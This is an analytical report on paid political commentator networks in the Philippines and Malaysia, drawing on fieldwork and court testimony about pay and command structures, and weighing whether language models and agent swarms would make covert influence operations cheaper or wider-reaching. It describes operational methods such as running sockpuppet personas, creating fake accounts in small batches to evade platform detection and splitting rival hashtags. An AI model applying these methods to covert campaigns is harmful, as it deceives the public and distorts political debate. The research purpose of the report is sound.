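# Paid Commentator Networks in the Philippines and Malaysia, and What They Imply for Influence Operations Run with Language Models

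## Background: paid commentators, the two countries and the claim about language models

Paid commentator networks are groups of people who post, comment and attack opponents online for a political client while posing as ordinary people. Politicians and state bodies in the Philippines and Malaysia have used them for well over a decade, mainly on their own citizens. Interest in these networks has grown since late 2022, when chatbots that write fluent text on request became widely available. Software that writes for almost nothing should make such work far more common and effective if writing was the expensive or limiting part, but should change less if something else held it back. The two countries offer a way to check, because people there ran these operations by hand for years before the software existed, and some have described what clients got for their money.

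### Terms

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it or how coordinated it is. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, use a similar definition, "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". The message may be true under either definition, because the defining feature is concealment. Some operations do not try to change anyone's mind, and instead aim to rouse people who already agree or to draw attention away from an awkward story.

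A paid commentator is a person who posts or comments for a political client, without disclosing it, in return for cash, goods or job security. *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (Ong and Cabañes, 2019), based on more than three years of fieldwork in the Philippines, describes junior staff in politicians' offices who run fake Facebook accounts for no extra money because their superiors make it a condition of promotion.

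In Malaysia, a "cybertrooper" is a politically aligned online commentator who works in a coordinated group. Writers on Malaysia differ over whether the word implies payment. Johns and Cheong, in *Feeling the Chill*, discuss cybertrooping on Malaysian Twitter as the use of paid actors to manipulate political discussion. Ibrahim (2017), in *Up close and personal with Umno cyber troopers*, profiled a well-known blogger who started as a volunteer and was doing the work almost full-time nine years later. Because the word covers both paid commentators and volunteers, a count of cybertroopers can include people who are not paid.

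Thread flooding means filling the comments under a post or news story so that one view appears to dominate. Malaysian cybertroopers have worked on the large platforms, in the comment sections of news sites and on forums such as Lowyat.net, according to Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia*. They post as invented people (sockpuppetry) and use many of these fake profiles together to suggest broad support (digital astroturfing).

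A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. In training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a document with the actual word, then adjusts the model to improve its predictions. After many rounds of this on an enormous amount of text, the model can write comments, articles or computer code on request. An agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions with software, such as running accounts and answering replies, with little human direction.

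### The Philippines

Philippine parties form around personalities. Most candidates come from elite families and, according to Ong and Cabañes, do not and cannot distinguish themselves by ideology or policy, so they compete by cultivating an image that appeals to poorer voters. Advertising and public relations people are therefore central to campaigns. Much of the campaigning takes place on Facebook, and observers have nicknamed the country the social media capital of the world.

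The country also has a large outsourcing industry, which does office and call-centre work for foreign companies, and many freelancers who find jobs through online platforms. These workers tend to be young and well educated, and their jobs offer little prestige or security. One leading producer of disinformation told Ong and Cabañes that having so much talent at hand was like sitting on a "stockpile of digital weapons". Evidently, many people could write for a campaign before language models arrived. This is a first reason to doubt that text was scarce, but it doesn't show how much of a campaign's budget went to writers.

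Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after a campaign marked by imposter news websites and false endorsements from the Pope. Many accounts of trolling there start with him, but Ong and Cabañes warn against blaming the industry on one administration. In the 2019 midterm elections, both government and opposition candidates mobilised what Ong and Cabañes call click armies.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Duterte in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, but the alliance soon collapsed. According to ABC News' *Philippine Senate opening the politically volatile impeachment trial* (2026), the authorities arrested the former president in 2025 on orders of the International Criminal Court, and the House of Representatives, which Marcos's allies dominate, impeached the vice president in June 2026. She first took the witness stand on 4 December. AFP's *Duterte decries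 impeachment trial as ploy to end presidential bid* (2026) reports that a guilty verdict on a charge of unexplained wealth would bar her from the 2028 presidential race. The two camps now have strong reasons to campaign against each other, including online.

### Malaysia

The Barisan Nasional coalition, led by the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), governed Malaysia from independence in 1957 until 2018, and throughout that time it was the dominant client for political work of any kind. It also held a near-monopoly over the traditional media, which made the internet valuable to everyone else.

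During the campaign for the March 2008 general election, Al Jazeera's *Malaysia poll battle goes online* reported that prominent bloggers were standing as candidates and that the government had sent out its own "cyber-troopers". Barisan Nasional kept power but lost its two-thirds majority in parliament. *The ‘Fake News’ Label and Politicisation of Malaysia’s Elections* (Haciyakupoglu, 2018) links this result partly to the opposition's skill online. The government then set up a new media unit and recruited political bloggers, who later became cybertroopers, according to *State-sponsored disinformation through digital media in Malaysia* (Leong and Loh). Some of the recruits had been critics of the government. Because Al Jazeera had reported on cybertroopers before the vote, the 2008 setback seems to have expanded an existing practice.

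In 2018 Barisan Nasional lost a general election for the first time. The prime minister, Najib Razak, faced allegations that money from a state investment fund, 1MDB, had ended up in his personal account. Mahathir Mohamad, who had been an UMNO prime minister for 22 years, led the winning coalition, Pakatan Harapan. Because Barisan Nasional had recruited the bloggers, its defeat is a rare natural test of what happens to paid commentators when their client loses power.

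No bloc has dominated since. The 2022 election produced a hung parliament, after which Anwar Ibrahim of Pakatan Harapan became prime minister in partnership with his old rivals in Barisan Nasional. The partners still compete against each other in state elections. In July 2026 Barisan Nasional won 48 of the 56 seats in Johor, and Pakatan Harapan won eight (AsiaOne, *Malaysia PM's coalition routed by key partner in Johor state poll*, 2026). By December Anwar's coalition had lost every state poll of the year (Lopez, *After 3 successive state election setbacks, can PM Anwar turn the tide*, 2026). Barisan Nasional has meanwhile been negotiating over seats with a third bloc, Perikatan Nasional, which includes the Islamist party PAS, but CNA's *BN reminds PN it won’t play second fiddle* (2026) found no commitment to a pact. A general election must be held before 17 February 2028, according to Hassan's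 *A Jolting Autopsy on Malaysia’s Recent Elections* (2026).

Cybertroopers therefore now have several possible clients instead of one obvious one, and their work continues. Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* (2026), which retells Malaysian press reports, describes teams with central coordinators, state-level chiefs and ordinary operators on monthly pay.

### What an operation needs

Whoever runs it, and in either country, an influence operation draws on the same inputs:

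- A client with money sets the political aim and pays for the work.
- A broker connects the client with people and accounts, and helps keep the client's name out of sight.
- Workers plan the campaign, write, post and reply.
- Accounts that survive carry the messages until the platform finds and removes them.
- An audience of real people follows those accounts or reads the threads where they post.
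- Text puts the client's message into words.
- Timing brings the messages out while the public is paying attention.

Timing is the least obvious of these. According to Sunway University, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw pro-government bots surge on Twitter immediately after Malaysia announced the date of its 2018 election. If the operators had stayed silent for a week at that point, they would have found it hard to make up for it later, however many posts they had ready.

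The inputs also affect one another. Goldstein and colleagues point out that investigators often discover an operation because its accounts paste the same sentences repeatedly. An operator with more varied text may therefore lose fewer accounts. Money can buy some of the other inputs outright, such as labour or access to a popular page, but it is less useful for buying the trust a page owner has built over years.

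### The claim and the counterclaim

Goldstein and colleagues expect language models to make propaganda cheaper to produce, which would draw in more actors and make campaigns easier to scale. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, extend the argument to groups of agents with lasting identities, which they expect to coordinate, test messages and adapt faster and more cheaply than human teams can.

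The opposing view is that text was never scarce. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that the bottleneck "has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that people are hard to persuade even when a message reaches them. However, much of their evidence on persuasion comes from open political advertising in the United States, and a comment disguised as a neighbour's may work differently.

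The Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016 can support either side. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the operation as an example of the limits on cost, pace and revision that come with human operators, which AI could lift. But the posts were written and few people saw them, which is also what one would expect if the difficulty was distribution.

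### Cost bottleneck and reach bottleneck

Part of the disagreement comes from using "bottleneck" to mean two things. The cost bottleneck is the input that takes up most of an operation's budget. The reach bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits how many real people the operation reaches or influences. The two may or may not be the same input.

Take an invented campaign for mayor in a Philippine town, with 100,000 pesos to spend each month.

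| What the money buys | Pesos a month | Real people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ten writers who comment from invented profiles | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Paid posts on the town's most popular page | 25,000 | 95,000 |
| Phones, SIM cards and replacement accounts | 10,000 | None directly |
| A coordinator | 5,000 | None directly |

Writing is the largest cost in this example, at 60 per cent of the budget, but reach depends mainly on access to the popular page, which accounts for 95 per cent of the people reached. If the campaign replaced its writers with a language model that cost 1,000 pesos a month and did the job equally well, the monthly bill would fall from 100,000 pesos to 41,000, and the cost per person reached from 1 peso to 0.41. The campaign would still reach 100,000 people. Posting ten times as many comments would add little if they appeared in the same threads and were seen by the same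 5,000 readers.

The campaign's reach then depends on how it spends the 59,000 pesos it has saved. If posts on two similar pages with different followers are for sale at the same price, it can buy both and reach 290,000 people. If the town has only one popular page, the owner may raise the price. Cheap text can thus widen an operation's reach even where a lack of text was not what limited it, provided that money can buy more of whatever did.

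The example would turn out differently in a town where people got their news from hundreds of small comment threads and moderators deleted repeated messages. The number of threads the campaign could flood would then depend on how many distinct comments it had, so text would be the reach bottleneck.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence on cost is a budget or payroll. If it showed that writers received the largest share of the money, that would support the claim that language models make operations cheap. Spending mostly on influencers, advertising or brokers' fees would count against the claim, because a language model doesn't directly replace any of those.

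Evidence that operators could not flood some threads, or turned clients away, because they had too few writers would support the claim about reach. Operations that adopted language models, kept the same accounts and then reached a larger real audience would support it more strongly. Operators who pasted the same lines for years without losing readers would support the opposing view, as would automated operations that produced a lot of text that almost nobody read.

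A useful comparison would hold the text constant and vary the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to this. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting accounts was a likely reason. That favours the opposing view, but the posts also differed in wording, and the example came from a network linked to Russia.

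Agents could undermine both positions. If they can win real followers and keep accounts alive with little human labour, AI would ease the limit on reach even if text was never scarce. Evidence of this would be agents repeatedly building real followings for new accounts. In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*), though they judged that the components were advancing quickly and becoming easier to obtain.

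## Fieldwork in the Philippines: who hires, who writes and who posts

For *When Disinformation Studies Meets Production Studies*, Ong and Cabañes (2019) did a year of fieldwork in Manila, from December 2016 to December 2017, asking people involved in real campaigns who does the work and on what terms. They found three ranks of workers. Strategists from the advertising industry plan the campaign, anonymous influencers bring the audience and much of the wit, and fake account operators fill the comment threads.

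### How the researchers found their informants

After reading about students in Macedonia who ran fake news sites for American readers, the researchers set out to learn whether Filipino online workers were producing propaganda for foreign clients. A year later they had found no sweatshops doing this, but they had met many people who worked for Filipino politicians.

The researchers started with acquaintances in advertising who had worked on the May 2016 elections. These strategists introduced the researchers to the people they had hired. The researchers interviewed 20 people for 90 to 120 minutes each: six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine fake account operators. They also followed more than 20 public Facebook groups, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts, some for Duterte and some against him. A few informants shared the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could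 compare what people said in interviews with what they had posted.

The checking was useful because informants chose their words carefully. A 29-year-old strategist whom the researchers call Aisa said that her firm never used fake news to promote a mayoral candidate, only "supplemental accounts". These turned out to be Facebook pages that claimed to collect independent local news while spreading memes in the candidate's favour.

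Money was harder to check because informants would not say how campaigns were financed. The researchers learned how people earned their pay but little about the amounts. They also had a gap at the bottom of the hierarchy, where most of the operators they interviewed worked in politicians' own offices. They knew of freelancers and of offices run like call centres, but had not formally interviewed anyone from either group in person. One would expect to find a payroll of commenters in those groups, so the fieldwork lacks the evidence that would help most with the cost bottleneck.

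### Strategists

The people at the top hold senior posts in small local advertising and public relations firms and take political clients on the side. They win clients through reputation and showmanship. A strategist called Kimberly would list her successes with commercial brands and celebrities. Another, Grace, preferred to give a demonstration. She won one client by telling him to go online at six in the evening, when he watched her influencers make a hashtag trend worldwide.

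A strategist writes the communication plan, manages the budget, hires everyone else and often runs a few fake accounts. None of the six strategists disclosed a fee, but Dom, a creative director in her forties, earned more from advising politicians at election time than from any of her other sidelines. According to Ong and Cabañes, the work also introduces a chief strategist to powerful people in politics and business, and may lead to a government post after the campaign.

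Strategists tended to talk about the work as if it were a game or a television drama. Grace likened herself to Olenna Tyrell, a character in *Game of Thrones* who secretly arranges the murder of a king. Rachel, 28, said she would like her firm to stop paying journalists to plant or delete stories, and considered online campaigning cleaner. Strategists also complained that politicians undervalued them and still cared more about getting into the top newspapers. Because they felt undervalued and made their living selling these services, they may well have exaggerated what the services could do.

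The strategists are more believable about automated accounts, because they could have sold these to clients but were wary of them. One compared bots to the white walkers in *Game of Thrones*, calling them stupid, obvious and easy to kill. She said that bots could not inspire engagement, and strategists preferred to pay people who knew how Filipinos joke and argue online. That was in 2017, when a typical bot repeated fixed messages. A language model can vary its wording and reply to people, so the complaint that bots are obvious is weaker now.

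### Anonymous influencers

The middle rank consists of people who anonymously own popular pages. Most of those Ong and Cabañes met ran three to six accounts, which had between 50,000 and 2 million followers. They posted jokes, celebrity gossip or inspirational quotes, and mixed in paid material without disclosing it. Their day jobs were in programming, marketing or search engine optimization.

Strategists usually recruited influencers they knew from campaigns for consumer brands. Georgina, a 28-year-old transgender woman with a degree in computer engineering, had turned to digital marketing after employers in her field kept rejecting her. She started an account that posted bland, cheerful quotes and slowly built a following. Telephone companies hired her first, then celebrities, then politicians. Georgina got most of her side jobs from Kimberly and in turn put together teams of other influencers.

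The strategist supplies a message and a hashtag, and each influencer adapts them into posts that their page's followers would expect to see. Ong's *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines* describes transgender influencers who each ran about six accounts and switched voices between them. They used male accounts for inspirational praise of a client, female "bikini troll" accounts to draw followers with sexual photographs, and gay male accounts to mock the client's opponents with the snarky humour for which Filipino gay culture is known.

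Strategists compared the likes and retweets that each influencer had earned and paid the most successful ones more, sometimes adding the latest iPhone or a meeting with a celebrity. Brands used the same kind of contract but also monitored the tone of posts, whereas politicians did not approve posts in advance or read reports afterwards. The influencers therefore had an incentive to be outrageous. One team that had orders to attack a politician produced a racist meme about his dark skin. It went viral, and the strategist complained that the team had "gone too far", apparently because the meme nearly won sympathy for the politician. When Dom was building a wholesome image for a client, one of her influencers started pairing the campaign's messages with photographs of shirtless male celebrities.

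Strategists put up with this because the pages came with genuine followers, and because the influencers were better than the strategists at judging what those followers would share.

Influencers saw nothing unusual in the work, since they promoted soft drinks and films in much the same way. Their main worry was losing followers. Georgina said this happened when clients insisted on obvious slogans and hashtags, because people then decided that the page's owner was *bayaran*, a paid stooge. If she is right, an influencer can post only so much paid political content before followers begin to leave. Influencers also hacked and stole one another's accounts, mainly those with large followings, because these earned more.

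### Fake account operators

Some operators are junior staff in a politician's office, some are freelancers who earn a daily rate for a set number of posts or comments, and some work shifts in an office that resembles a call centre, often in a province where the politician is strong. Trolling by junior staff was the most common kind of political trolling that Ong and Cabañes saw. The chief of staff typically ran a couple of fake accounts and expected the juniors to do the same. Chiefs offered the prospect of promotion and also appealed to *pakikisama*, or getting along with others, and *utang na loob*, the duty to repay a debt of gratitude.

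The strategists prepared the operators' text and images and set the schedule. Each operator had to post a prescribed number of messages a day in Facebook community groups, on news sites and on rival politicians' pages. They also liked and shared what the influencers had posted. Many messages were just greetings, which kept a group busy and made an account look like a neighbour's. Others praised the client or started arguments with a rival's supporters, often about their grammar.

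Few operators enjoyed the work. Ong reports that many lower-level workers spoke of pressure, intimidation and harassment from bosses and clients, and that some set limits, such as mocking an opponent's grammar but never a woman's sex life. Risa, a 26-year-old law student, had worked for a mayoral candidate whose chief of staff made her and other recent graduates run fake profiles without extra pay. Her colleagues' bikini accounts attracted 500 new friends, while hers had 20, and the researchers suspected her of sabotage. With so few friends on the account, hardly anyone in her own network would have seen the text the campaign gave her, whatever it said.

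Operators dreaded exposure. They said it was "game over" when another user called out an account as fake, and the operator usually fell silent. Some of their accounts predated their political work because the owners had once used them in pyramid selling schemes, where sellers needed to show that they had many friends. That history, which no script could supply, presumably made the accounts more convincing than ones created a week earlier.

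### From the client's brief to the comment thread

Ong and Cabañes disguised the campaigns they studied, so no single one appears in full. Their informants' accounts nevertheless fit together into a sequence.

A client comes to a strategist with a problem, such as an election, a scandal or a bill that needs public support. Many clients give no further direction. Rachel once drafted the objectives for a veteran politician running for president, and he didn't bother to scrutinise them. The strategist then chooses a few core messages, decides where the public should see them, draws up a schedule and gives each account a role, such as introducing a message, amplifying it or provoking an argument. For an attack, the strategist looks for influencers whose pages are already aggressive.

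The invented profiles need more preparation. Strategists write a manual for the important ones, covering the character's social background, personality, daily routine and politics, because several people may run the same profile in shifts. Dom had one such profile, an attractive and well-educated young woman. It went wrong when an operator captioned a beach photograph "I'm so relax", a small mistake that did not fit the character's expensive education.

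Georgina would then agree on a time with a team of ten influencers, who would all post the hashtag at once, each in the style of their own page. Their followers, mostly real people but also some fake account operators, shared the posts. If the hashtag trended on Twitter, journalists might report on it, and the campaign would then reach people who had never seen the original posts. Teams could also keep a rival's hashtag from trending by promoting near-copies of it. Grace gave the example of circulating "he5rt" and "h3art" so that posts that would have used "heart" were split among the three versions.

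Meanwhile, the operators worked through their quotas in the comment threads. They aimed to make the client's supporters feel that they were in the majority, so that they would speak up and continue the campaign without pay. Before a planned media event, a team could spend 24 hours together monitoring the platforms, posting and commenting. Some of these sessions took place in a politician's office in the provinces and others in a five-star hotel room that the strategist had booked. The hotel was partly a perk that helped people feel better about work they found shameful.

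The sessions suggest that labour did run short at times. When a campaign has only one day to react, agents that draft and post around the clock would be valuable, even if commenters were easy to find during the rest of the year.

### Fifty posts or five

Georgina, who managed teams of influencers, noticed that those who admired a candidate came up with 30 to 50 posts a day, while those who did not support the candidate came up with about five. This is one manager's impression, but she had an obvious reason to pay attention to how much her teams produced.

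It is also fairly good evidence that writing could be in short supply. The country had plenty of people who could write for a campaign, but many of them seem to have done as little as they could get away with. A language model's output doesn't depend on whether its user likes the candidate, so a non-supporter might use one to produce 50 posts in the time that five used to take.

It is less clear how much the client would gain. Influencers who disliked a client often passed the job to a colleague who was a real fan, so campaigns already had an easy way to find enthusiastic influencers. The additional posts would also first reach the same followers, some of whom may tire of the page. But each post is another chance to produce something that people share widely, which was valuable to the strategists because they paid for engagement.

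### What brokers sell

By the 2022 elections the business had become more specialised. *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who had done paid work in covert campaigns, eight leads and 14 staff. Six field researchers with contacts in government, marketing and outsourcing spent four months finding them. They conducted 27 interviews and kept the 22 in which they could confirm that the person had been paid regularly for such work.

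Gaw and colleagues treat an influence operation as an online broker between politicians and voters, similar to the community leaders Philippine politicians have long relied on to deliver votes in return for money or favours. The politician's representative deals with a lead, who runs a small team of content creators, data analysts and "trolls" and brings in video editors or minor influencers when needed. The staff never deal with the client. One man joined through a friend, who gave him the name of a dummy account. Whoever ran the account told him what to do and how he would get paid.

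A politician can hire a copywriter or buy advertising openly. Gaw and colleagues identify four things that covert brokers add:

- **A standing organisation.** The team already has workers, accounts and a set of methods, and can serve several clients at once or lend staff from one campaign to another.
- **Freedom to invent a reputation.** An official campaign has to work with what the public knows about the candidate. One covert team made a video that presented its client as the reincarnation of Manuel Quezon, a former president whom he happened to resemble.
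- **Relationships with many communities at once.** A village leader knows one village, whereas an operation can study dozens of online groups and adapt its accounts to each.
- **Deniability.** Some brokers set up make-believe firms to handle the money and dissolve them when the work is finished.

Accounts take a good deal of labour. A troll manager, whom the study calls Bayawan, began with 50, which he listed in a spreadsheet. He registered them with SIM cards, checked their messages on a spare phone and gave each a persona, with names and photographs taken from people he knew. He made new accounts in small batches, hours apart, so that Facebook would not notice, and tried to build up a following of 10,000. At one point he had to make 1,500 accounts. He thought that 500 were worth about 100,000 pesos, or 200 pesos each. (The study converts this sum to 5,600 dollars, which must be a slip.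 At the rate it uses elsewhere, the sum is about 2,000.)

Other sellers charge for apparent popularity. One strategist described "like guarantors", who promise an agreed number of likes, shares and comments. Clients have trouble judging such a service. Another strategist said he had to send the main public relations team reports showing which posts had made an impact. If those reports count likes the campaign paid for, the team learns little from them about the real audience.

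The evidence for the four mechanisms comes mainly from people who sell the service, and Gaw and colleagues did not test whether the communities in question responded. It therefore shows more about what brokers offer than about what voters receive. Deniability is the exception, because it does not depend on persuading anybody. It is also the mechanism that a language model is least able to replace. A politician who used one to write comments would still need somebody else to post them and risk getting caught.

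### Scripts, jokes and followers

The comments operators pasted into threads were cheap in both periods. Politicians' staff posted them for no extra pay, and by 2022 the basic requirement for staff was to know how to use the platforms and a spreadsheet. Neither group of researchers describes a campaign that turned down work for lack of commenters. In an office like Risa's, a language model would relieve junior staff of an unpleasant task but save the campaign almost no money. It could save more in offices that resemble call centres, if commenters' wages are a large part of their costs.

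Strategists depended on influencers for convincing local language, and a slip as small as "I'm so relax" could spoil a carefully built character. Ong contrasts this with China, where the state has paid people by the post and given them inflexible instructions, and readers can easily recognise the result. By 2022 some Philippine teams had made rewriting a separate job. A coordinator on the opposition side told Gaw and colleagues that the central message went to "brand advocates", who reworded it until it felt natural to their target group. A language model that is good at Filipino slang could do much of that rewording.

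The value of the influencers' wit is hard to separate from the value of their audience, because strategists paid for both together. Pay that rises with likes rewards both funny posts and large followings. One would have to compare influencers with equally large followings, or post the same joke on pages of different sizes, and the fieldwork contains no such comparison.

The available evidence suggests that campaigns pay for an influencer's audience more than for her writing. Gaw and Arugay, writing for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, found that campaigns hired influencers for their social capital, past performance and political notoriety, and paid premiums to those who would switch camps or redouble their efforts at the height of a campaign. A rival politician's well-known supporter is worth paying for because people know whose side she used to be on, which has little to do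 with how well she writes. Georgina, too, built her following on quotes that anyone could have copied, and her advantage over a newcomer was the years she had put in.

The clickbait company Twinmark Media Enterprises bought writing and audiences separately. According to Ong and Cabañes, it paid its writers, mostly recent graduates of good journalism schools, about 13,000 pesos a month. The 100,000 pesos that Bayawan later quoted for 500 fake accounts would have paid one of these writers for more than seven months. Twinmark also paid celebrities to repost its stories, and when it wanted more political business it bought Facebook groups and pages that already had many followers, so good writers were evidently not enough to solve its distribution problem. Researchers and page managers could make as little as 106 euros a month, while a writer made about 229.

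Operators' need for original text has also changed with how strictly platforms enforce their rules. In the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, the journalist Regine Cabato recalls a troll farm employee who told her in 2019 that the platforms were cracking down. Workers had to customise their messages and fill their accounts with non-political posts so that the accounts would pass as real. A language model would have helped greatly with this work. By the 2025 midterm elections, Cabato saw campaigns returning to generic, copied posts, which she connects with weaker enforcement by Facebook. AI tools that could customise text automatically were available by then, and some operators used them, including a public relations firm that OpenAI caught using ChatGPT. But an operator has less reason to pay for original comments when nobody removes copied ones, even if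 a language model makes the original ones cheap.

Influencers who sell access to audiences have become more organised. *Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) draws on six months of fieldwork around the 2025 elections, with case studies in Laoag and Cebu. It describes a shift from a few very famous influencers in 2016 to many smaller, harder-to-trace ones in 2019. In some regions, local influencers now form groups that work without an advertising firm, share out jobs among their members and help to set market prices. Such groups could claim part of whatever a campaign saves on writing.

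## Testimony and insider accounts from Malaysia: pay, command and the loss of funding in 2018

Researchers in the Philippines learned who did paid commentary there but were not shown a payroll. Rizal Mansor described something close to one to a Malaysian court in September 2020. He was a former aide to Rosmah Mansor, whose husband, Najib Razak, was prime minister from 2009 to 2018. Rizal testified that Rosmah had given him RM100,000 in cash every month (about 24,000 US dollars at the 2020 exchange rate) for a team of cybertroopers, and he told the court what each rank earned.

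### Rosmah's payroll

Rosmah was on trial for corruption over a contract to supply solar power to rural schools in the state of Sarawak, and the cybertroopers were a side issue. Rizal had worked in the First Lady of Malaysia division, an office that handled only the affairs of the prime minister's wife. Yatim and Syed Jaafar (2020), in *Rosmah spent RM100,000 a month on cybertroopers to defend reputation — ex-aide*, report his account of how the cybertrooper team began. In 2012 Rosmah was worried about her image. People online were discussing her expensive handbags, her daughter's lavish wedding and her use of government jets, and some said she was the real prime minister. She told Rizal to form a team to find and rebut such posts.

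Under cross-examination, Rizal described three ranks. According to Malay Mail (2020), he paid four team leaders RM5,000 a month each, including a well-known blogger called Papagomo. Another 12 to 15 bloggers received RM3,000, and about 30 people who worked on Facebook received between RM1,500 and RM2,000. Bernama's *‘Papagomo’, ‘Parpukari’ among cybertroopers paid to back-up Rosmah* (2020) gives the number of leaders as three or four. The sum then looks like this:

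| Rank | People | Monthly pay each (RM) | Monthly total (RM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leaders | 3–4 | 5,000 | 15,000–20,000 |
| Bloggers | 12–15 | 3,000 | 36,000–45,000 |
| Facebook commentators | 30 | 1,500–2,000 | 45,000–60,000 |
| Whole team | 45–49 | | 96,000–125,000 |

Wages therefore account for roughly all of the RM100,000. The real total must have been near the bottom of this range, unless Rizal had other funding.

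Free Malaysia Today's *Cyber troopers paid RM3,000 monthly to counter negative reports, says Rosmah’s ex-aide* (2020) seems to include the leaders among the 12 to 15 bloggers. That would lower the bill to between RM87,000 and RM113,000 and the headcount to between 42 and 45, which is closer to Bernama's figure of about 40 cybertroopers.

The number of teams is also unclear. The Malaysian Insight quotes Rizal as saying there were three to four leaders "in each team", which suggests more than one. But two complete teams would have cost at least RM174,000 a month. If leaders were a separate rank, doubling only their number would still have brought the monthly bill to at least RM111,000. The simplest reading is that Rizal's figures cover everyone he paid.

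This is the best evidence from either country that the cost of labour can limit an operation. The press reports of his testimony mention no spending on advertising, software or fake accounts. The Facebook commentators were paid the least individually, but together they received nearly half of the money.

Labour included more than writing, however, because the team also had to monitor social media, decide what needed an answer and post the answers. Readers already knew bloggers such as Papagomo, so part of their pay may have been for their audiences, as it was for the influencers Ong and Cabañes met in Manila. Rizal's figures don't separate pay for writing from pay for other tasks or for an audience. A blogger earned at least RM1,000 more than a Facebook commentator, but the difference could reflect longer posts, a larger readership or simply what bloggers could ask for.

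The testimony is much less useful for judging reach, because nobody seems to have told the court how many people read the team's posts. The closest thing to a measure of success is Rosmah's opinion of her own aide, Rizal, who recalled that she was so pleased with how he had handled matters concerning her during the 2013 general election that she gave him the title of Datuk in 2014.

### How far to trust the testimony

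Rosmah's lawyer, Jagjit Singh, accused Rizal of keeping much of the money. When Singh pointed out that there were no receipts, Rizal agreed and said none had been needed. *Rizal* (Yatim, 2020) reports that the defence calculated that the monthly payments did not add up to RM100,000. Rizal denied keeping the difference and offered to prepare a list of the people he had paid.

By Rizal's own figures, he paid people at least RM87,000 a month, which would have left him no more than RM13,000, a small part of the budget. If he kept a large part of it, he must have paid fewer people than he said, or paid them less.

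Jagjit suggested that this had happened. He named several pro-Rosmah bloggers who said they had belonged to the team and received nothing. Rizal replied that some of them weren't on his list. He later admitted that some cybertroopers had not received their pay, but repeated that he sometimes gave the money to one person, who distributed it to others active on Facebook. His rates may therefore describe what he handed over rather than what the commentators received. If a middleman kept a share, replacing the comments could have cost the client less or more than the commentators' earnings suggest, depending on whether anyone still needed the middleman.

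Some of what looks like commentators' wages may, in short, have been a broker's cut.

Jagjit also argued that the cash came from the Prime Minister's Office, not Rosmah herself. Rizal said he knew only that he had collected it from her by hand. Neither this argument nor the one about unpaid bloggers contradicts the team's existence. Jagjit even said that Rosmah would not have needed cybertroopers if Rizal had done his job well. The team's existence is therefore the best-supported part of the story, while the account of how the money was divided rests on Rizal alone. Because Jagjit was accusing him of theft, Rizal had a reason to quote rates that used up the budget. The close match between the wages and the RM100,000 is thus weaker confirmation than it first appears.

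Rizal also had reason to please the prosecution, which had charged him too and dropped the charges in January 2020. The Malaysian Insight reports that it dropped them in return for his testimony and that he later entered witness protection, but Rizal denied in court that he had made a deal to implicate Rosmah. Her lawyers tried to stop the media from covering his testimony, calling parts of it hearsay and character assassination. The judge, Zaini Mazlan, refused their request, according to *Rosmah Mansor allegedly spent RM100,000 per month on cybertroopers* (Wong, 2020).

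Zaini convicted Rosmah in September 2022. She had claimed that Rizal and others conspired against her, and Free Malaysia Today's *Rosmah’s defence merely a denial of corruption, says judge* (2022) quotes Zaini's description of her defence as "a bare denial devoid of credible evidence". But none of the three charges concerned the cybertroopers, so the judge did not have to decide what they earned.

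The conviction is now less certain. On 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed Rosmah to introduce new evidence (The Star, *Appeals court allows Rosmah to adduce additional evidence in solar hybrid project*, 2026). It comes from another prosecution witness, who says that prosecutors pressured him. Anbalagan reports in Free Malaysia Today that the judges considered the evidence relevant to Rizal's role and capable of creating reasonable doubt, but did not decide whether it was true. They set the appeal for October. The new evidence doesn't directly concern the payroll, but if it damages Rizal's credibility on the bribes, his account of the payroll will also be less credible.

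Even so, Rizal is the only source on the pay of Malaysian commentators who ran the payroll himself, testified under oath and faced questioning by a hostile lawyer.

### Who gave the orders

Rizal's team had one client and a short chain of command. UMNO's operation was much larger, and the best evidence of how the party gave instructions comes from documents. Cheong (2020), in *Cybertrooping and the online manipulation of political communication in Malaysia*, analysed 125 emails from before the 2013 general election. The senders used pseudonyms and gave instructions for social media activity, and many of the emails were labelled "Online Deployment Strategy".

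Documents like these have an advantage over interviews because their writers were trying to run a campaign, not impress a researcher. The pseudonyms make it harder to tell who was in charge, so Cheong compared the emails with more than 400 news reports and with interviews with politicians, journalists and activists. Cheong also analysed themes in tweets from street protests. The thesis won the Association of Internet Researchers' Best Dissertation Award in 2021, according to King's College London's *Niki Cheong*.

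The emails are strong evidence that somebody planned the commentary centrally, but weaker evidence of what people posted, since workers don't always follow instructions. Philippine influencers often departed from theirs, which sometimes dismayed the strategists.

Cheong sees cybertrooping as an attempt to hold on to power by covert means where control of the media and the threat of prosecution were not enough. This helps to explain why a government that could put pressure on newspapers also targeted the comment threads under their stories, where it had less control over what thousands of people wrote.

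Insiders also describe central direction. *As funding dries up, Umno cybertroopers fade away or switch sides*, Razak's news report from June 2018, dates the formal organisation of UMNO's online activists to 2012, when the party put them under its information technology bureau and new media unit. An anonymous cybertrooper told Razak that cybertroopers worked in informal teams. Senior UMNO leaders decided which issues to push, and coordinators passed these on to the teams. Sworn testimony also dates Rosmah's team to 2012, and Cheong's emails come from the run-up to the 2013 election, so all three sources point to a build-up before that vote.

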